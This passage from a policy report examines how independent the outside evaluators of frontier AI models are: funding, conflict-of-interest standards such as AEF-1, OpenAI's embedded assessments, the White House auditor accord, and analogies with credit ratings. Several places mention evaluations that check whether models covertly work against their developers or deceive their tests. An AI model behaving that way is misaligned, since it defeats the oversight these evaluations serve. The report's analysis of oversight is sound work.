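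METR gave developers a narrower veto over its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. Shlegeris says METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies in the public report. He thinks comparisons put pressure on developers to behave better, but also make them less willing to share information.

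Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, takes money from both donors and AI developers. Its largest donor by far, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and several projects with OpenAI, including the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI.

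Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it would have full editorial independence. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. An evaluator can therefore have a financial interest in the industry even when no developer is paying it.

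### Apollo Research charges for its work

Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Unlike METR, it generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should follow the example of larger, established industries.

Apollo does not accept pay that depends on its results. Outside its contracts with the organisations it evaluates, it does not take grants or investments from them. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules keep the fee from depending on any single finding, but the developer still decides whether to hire Apollo again.

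### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own standard for independence, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum. METR also contributed to the standard, which runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in to tell readers what conditions they worked under.

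One condition is that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest. One item on the checklist, for example, is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside developers' offices. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no owner, governing body or other significant customer among the leading AI companies. It also opposes any payment that depends on the findings.

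In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. For example, its checklist question about jobs covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator can answer "no" while holding a job offer from the developer or a month after leaving the developer. Scientific journals usually go further back, and *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

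Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

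He cites METR's own disclosures for the Anthropic job talks, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist question required. AEF-1's general rule on conflicts could also cover a job offer, but the evaluator decides what is relevant under that rule, and a specific question would be harder to overlook.

Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule against control covers only the developer under assessment. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking the rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held. His example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's September conditions would rule out ownership by any leading developer,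 but a small investment may not count as ownership.

His other objections concern relatives and friends, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. Disclosure does little about that hope, because almost any evaluator that tests unreleased models wants the developer to invite it back. Redwood Research is partly an exception, since Shlegeris says losing its official relationships with developers would be a bummer but would not threaten its existence.

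Bak-Coleman goes further and says the industry has captured the evaluations. His cases are good evidence that the checklist misses important ties, but none shows that a tie changed a result.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

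Later that month OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to work to. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16 the company announced its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
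|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
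| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The work will last much longer than most earlier outside tests. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

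Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the most worrying behaviour appears in one of them. However, the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

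OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

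Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. Its assessment is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible acquisition also ties an evaluator to the developer, in a way that a fee disclosure would not reveal.

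Critics mostly objected to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

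Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce also says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

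More access could also make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. But he warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff find it harder to criticise them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether its internal safety controls were working. A committee of the company's board would then review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

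Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check.

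Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Transluce, at least, is doing that work for free.

### State and federal proposals

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers. Supporters argue that IVOs would understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition among them would keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that favours mandatory liability insurance instead, describes three versions:

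- **The FRONTIER Act**, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.
- **Connecticut's pilot** is part of a law that the state enacted in spring 2026. The consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification would help a developer in court without fully shielding it from liability.
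- **California's SB 813** would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.

According to the essay, developers under all three would typically choose and pay the organisation that certified them. The government would decide only which organisations were eligible.

### European rules

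The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Under a code of practice that describes how to comply with the act, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Fortune (2026) reported that some people read the act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. The article was about AVERI, a non-profit that OpenAI's former policy chief founded to promote such audits. The lowest of AVERI's proposed assurance levels is similar to the limited testing that outside evaluators already do.

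The code still leaves developers to arrange outside evaluations of their own models, so the evaluators' independence matters. The European AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself, so it can get evidence without relying on an assessor the developer chose. The act mentions access through the developer's programming interface and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed a draft measure that would specify these means. Under the draft, the Commission could inspect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run it, and would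 get every level of access the developer gives its employees.

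## How far the rating evidence applies to AI evaluators

No published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators become more lenient when they compete for developers' business. Any lesson from credit ratings therefore depends on how similar the two markets are, and they have both important similarities and large differences.

### The two markets side by side

| Feature | Credit ratings before 2008 | AI evaluation now | Leniency compared with ratings |
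|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The issuer, though Moody's and S&P rated nearly all corporate bonds anyway | The developer, for any unreleased model | More likely than in corporate bonds, similar to structured finance |
| Who pays | The issuer | Donors, governments and some developers | Less likely |
| Number of clients | Many companies, but few large arrangers of structured deals | A handful of leading developers | More likely |
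| Hiding an unwelcome result | Hard for corporate bonds, easy for structured deals | Depends on the contract | More likely, except under the strictest contracts |
| Common scale | AAA to D | None | More likely, and harder to detect |
| How soon errors show | Often years | Sometimes days for a released model's abilities, perhaps never for rare disasters | Less likely for abilities, more likely for disasters |
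| Legal benefits of a good result | Large | Few so far | Less likely, unless new laws add benefits |
| Liability for a bad assessment | Weak | Mostly unsettled | About the same |

The small number of clients may be the most worrying difference. A rating agency could lose one steel company with little harm to its business, but an evaluator of the most capable models has perhaps six possible clients. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews what economists and lawyers have learned about auditors, rating agencies and other outsiders who vouch for companies. A good reputation may fail to keep them honest if one client's fees are large enough, or if the market can't tell afterwards that they got something wrong. Both problems could easily arise with AI.

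The main reason for optimism is that METR and Transluce take no fees from the developers they assess. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an evaluator may soften its criticism because it wants access to the next AI model. When Bolton and colleagues' model is applied to evaluators, the value of being invited back replaces the fee, so an evaluator that charges nothing can face the same temptation as a paid rating agency.

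At least one AI evaluator has kept its access after an unflattering report. OpenAI chose METR for its embedded assessments five months after METR's unflattering evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only one case, and OpenAI had approved the report.

Leniency is hard even to define without a common scale. Researchers could say that a AAA rating required less subordination in 2007 than in 2004, but AI evaluations have no equivalent of AAA. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told the non-profit Fathom that she always has to work out with the client what a good result would be. The interviews in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* mostly concern AI products used by ordinary businesses, but leading developers also lack an agreed standard. An evaluator could please a client by choosing an easier test, and nobody could measure the difference on a rating scale.

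People who rely on credit ratings and people who rely on AI evaluations also have different reasons to check them. Investors lose money on a bad AAA bond, and some challenged S&P over its commercial mortgage ratings in 2011. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in the AI Frontiers essay that AI is different because many of its risks fall on bystanders. For example, a model could attack the computers of a hospital that was never the developer's customer.

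### Three evaluators and one published report

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its new model can complete at least 35 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. The true figure is 40 percent. The developer asks three evaluators to test the model and publishes only the lowest result. Each evaluator's result varies around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent.

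| | One evaluator | Three evaluators, lowest result published |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluators | 40 on average, with a 31% chance of falling below 35 | 31.5 on average, with a 67% chance |
| Evaluators who each report 5 points too low to please the developer | 35 on average, with a 50% chance | 26.5 on average, with an 88% chance |

The columns differ because of shopping, and the rows differ because of catering. Shopping does more damage here because it lowers the published result by 8.5 points even when every evaluator is honest.

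Now suppose the developer has to publish all three results, and readers average them. With honest evaluators, the chance that the average falls below 35 is only 19 percent, so three evaluators are better than one. With catering, the chance is 50 percent, the same as with a single catering evaluator, because publishing every result stops the developer from shopping for a favorable one but doesn't stop the evaluators from catering.

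A real developer could shop for a lenient evaluator without any evaluator producing an unwelcome result. Like an issuer of commercial mortgage securities, it could describe the job to three evaluators and hire the one that proposed the easiest tests. A disclosure rule would have to cover those early conversations too, and Skreta and Veldkamp explained why such a rule is hard to enforce for ratings.

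Specialisation makes it harder to shop for a favourable evaluation. Apollo Research mostly looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a developer can't easily get three opinions on the same question, though it can still choose which questions to ask.

The example also makes AI testing look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that honest evaluators are as likely to report too much danger as too little. An evaluator who is bad at getting a model to show what it can do will usually find too little. A developer looking for the lowest result would then tend to pick the least skilled evaluator, even if nobody meant to cheat.

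### How close is the analogy?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI. It would be based on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to oversee its own members under the SEC's supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that such a body would need protection from the companies funding it. They call issuer-paid credit ratings the "closest analogy" to developers funding their own evaluators.

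The analogy is weaker for the single standards body under discussion than for evaluators in general, because developers could not take their business to a more lenient one. Much of the evidence on ratings concerns what happens when issuers can do that. The industry might still gain too much influence over the body's board, and the body might grow lazy, as S&P did with its mortgage model.

Issuer-paid ratings match the White House accord much more closely, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor. A company that dislikes its auditor could presumably hire a different one next time, unless the contracts or the government prevent it.

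Nguyen and colleagues want to divide the work so that industry money can't affect the standards. Sources outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. This would prevent managers who want market share from influencing the criteria, which S&P failed to do, but it would not stop an evaluator from applying a good standard leniently.

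### Can licences keep competition honest?

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) think competition can work if the government sets the rules. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy those regulators' services. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and governments would audit their results. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

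Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar but voluntary system, in which developers that pass get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Its weakness compared with Hadfield and Clark's system is that developers can stay out if every verifier is strict, so verifiers as a group have a reason to keep their standards acceptable to developers.

The history of credit ratings is not a fair test of Hadfield and Clark's plan. The SEC recognised certain agencies, but it never set a maximum default rate for AAA bonds or withdrew recognition from agencies whose ratings exceeded one. Gujarat's pollution audits and New York's emissions tests are closer comparisons because the state set the standard in both. Some inspectors still seem to have been lenient.

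Hadfield and Clark's examples of outcomes include accidents involving self-driving cars and fraudulent transactions at banks. These happen often enough for a government to compare one private regulator's record with another's. But if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 percent under a bad regulator and 1 percent under a good one, the government could barely distinguish them after ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of ten such years would be 82 percent under the bad regulator and 90 percent under the good one. For risks like these, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods.

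Weil thinks this defeats the purpose of the plan. A government that knew enough to judge the IVOs' technical work could do much of it itself, and a government that didn't would not notice when the IVOs became lenient. He also objects to protecting certified developers from lawsuits, since they would then do only what earned the certificate. The DBRS episode supports that worry, because borrowing costs fell when a generous rating gained legal force.

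His argument about expertise is a bit overstated. The random re-checks in Gujarat did not require officials who could do every audit themselves. A government could pay a few experts to repeat some of the IVOs' tests, although this would not help much with judgements that no test can settle.

Weil is also too confident that competition pushes verifiers toward leniency. The estimated effect of competition on corporate bond ratings is small and disputed, and strong insurers paid S&P for a stricter rating. An AI developer might pay for a tough evaluation if the businesses buying its models cared about the difference and could understand it.

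### Insurers as referees

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer, or an evaluator it hired, would assess the developer and set the premium. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas an IVO would lose only its reputation or its licence. Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, and American car insurers still fund an institute that rates car safety.

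The plan works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would face only $10 million a year of that, or 1 percent, so it would have little reason to pay for a careful study of the risk. Weil accepts this. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all leading developers share the cost of a disaster caused by any of them, as nuclear operators do.

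Insurers may also lack the information to set sensible premiums. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses, and that they could charge more for developers that are hard to assess.

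The rating evidence gives a further reason for caution. Insurance companies bought many bonds with their own money before the crisis, but capital rules still gave them reasons to favor generous ratings. Having money at risk encourages accurate assessments only if a wrong assessment costs more than a lenient one saves. A minimum coverage rule would also lead developers to look for the cheapest insurer, and an insurer that expects no claims for ten years can offer a low price now.

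### Safeguards, and who is asking for them

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but want strict rules about their ties to developers. Their main safeguards are:

- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the companies they audit.
- An audit firm should not depend on any one client for a large part of its revenue, or mix auditing with consulting.
- Staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction.
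- Standard contract terms should stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- A body like the one that oversees American financial auditors should inspect the auditors' work and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

Some of these would be hard to meet in such a small industry. Rules for other auditors often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's revenue as too much to earn from one client. A firm that earned all its revenue in equal shares from the six companies in the White House accord would get almost 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other kinds of work.

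They also say auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. As with the missing ratings in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this works only if readers know what the auditor asked for. Transluce has promised to report this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* does not settle who should pay for audits. It argues that direct payment by developers risks turning audits into rubber stamps. It finds payment by insurers or regulators promising, but notes that there is little evidence on the alternatives and recommends none of them. In January 2026 it called for progress on the question by the end of the year, which is also the deadline for developers to hire their own auditors under the accord.

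Many people calling for more auditing would benefit from it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, Fortune reported, and AVERI has also received donations from employees of leading AI developers.

Audit firms have a more direct commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she says the White House accord should define who is qualified to assess developers and how assessors must handle conflicts of interest. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, an auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

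Accreditation would bring these firms customers and keep some competitors out. They may still be right about undercutting, as the below-cost audits in Gujarat suggest. But accreditation alone is weak protection. NRSRO status gave Moody's and S&P a valuable official position for decades without anyone checking that their standards stayed the same.

### Do access and skill matter more than fees?

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still do a poor job. Nguyen and colleagues say that scientists have not agreed on how to measure the most advanced models, and that developers decide what evaluators may see for each release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise says that companies choose when and how deeply to involve outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of advanced AI full-time.

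More access doesn't solve this by itself, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

The ratings crisis supports this objection. The CDOs that did worst were those for which S&P had departed least from its model, so using the same model honestly would have helped little. If current tests miss an AI model's most dangerous capabilities, changing who pays for the tests won't reveal those capabilities.

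Fees and skill are connected, though. Moody's neglected its mortgage data even though it could afford to buy more. An AI evaluator that is paid the same for a quick test as for a thorough one may also do less work, and a developer that prefers reassuring results has no reason to complain. Developers can also use access as a reward, so an evaluator needs guaranteed access partly in order to be independent.

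### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Pooled funding.** *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each developer might give 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate them between companies.

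Paying AI evaluators from a central fund is one of the better-supported ideas, because the Gujarat reform paid pollution auditors in a similar way. But those auditors could visit plants under a court's orders, whereas an AI developer could accept the fund's assessor and then show it very little. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put multi-year funding and access, including access to unreleased models, in the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

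If a third party assigns the evaluator, a developer can't shop for a lenient one, and the evaluator gains less by pleasing the developer. The United States never tried third-party assignment for credit ratings. The Gujarat audit reform included it, but nobody knows how much of the improvement there came from assignment alone.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with AI because evaluators specialise. A team that studies deception could be assigned to test for biological risks. A fund could instead choose at random among the teams qualified for each subject, but some subjects may have only one or two such teams.

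**Disclosure of all engagements.** Developers would publish the name of every evaluator they approached, what each proposed to test, and what it found. This removed the effect of shopping in the example with three evaluators, and it would also make it harder for a developer to suppress a report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an audit of the hiring software company HireVue as a case in which the client controlled publication and the public got a confused account of the results.

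Some findings would have to stay secret, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. The developer could still disclose that the test took place and give the full report to a regulator. Disclosure takes little effort and would make every other remedy easier to check, but the law would have to require it, since a developer with something to hide won't volunteer it.

In a re-check, a second evaluator with no stake in the result repeats some of the first one's tests. This is more practical for AI than for bonds, because testing a model's abilities may take days, while a default rate takes years to observe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat a whole audit with the same access as the first.

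A single re-check wouldn't prove much. If each evaluator's results vary by 10 points, the gap between them varies by about 14 points even without bias, so it would take about 32 comparisons to detect a 5-point bias clearly. The second evaluator would also need to test the same version of the model, and developers update models often.

It should probably also come from a different circle of people. Bak-Coleman (2026) describes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* how the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, former colleagues and links to AI companies. Two evaluators with the same training and assumptions may agree because they have made the same mistake, as Moody's and S&P did about house prices.

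**Liability.** Adding stronger legal penalties to these measures may not make evaluators more accurate. After Dodd-Frank increased the penalties for rating agencies, they seem to have protected themselves by giving lower ratings without becoming more accurate. Langenbucher thinks strict liability, which would make evaluators pay for failures even when they had been careful, is a poor fit for AI, and she would rely more on accreditation and rules about independence. An evaluator facing unlimited claims might also call every model dangerous, and developers would soon ignore its warnings.
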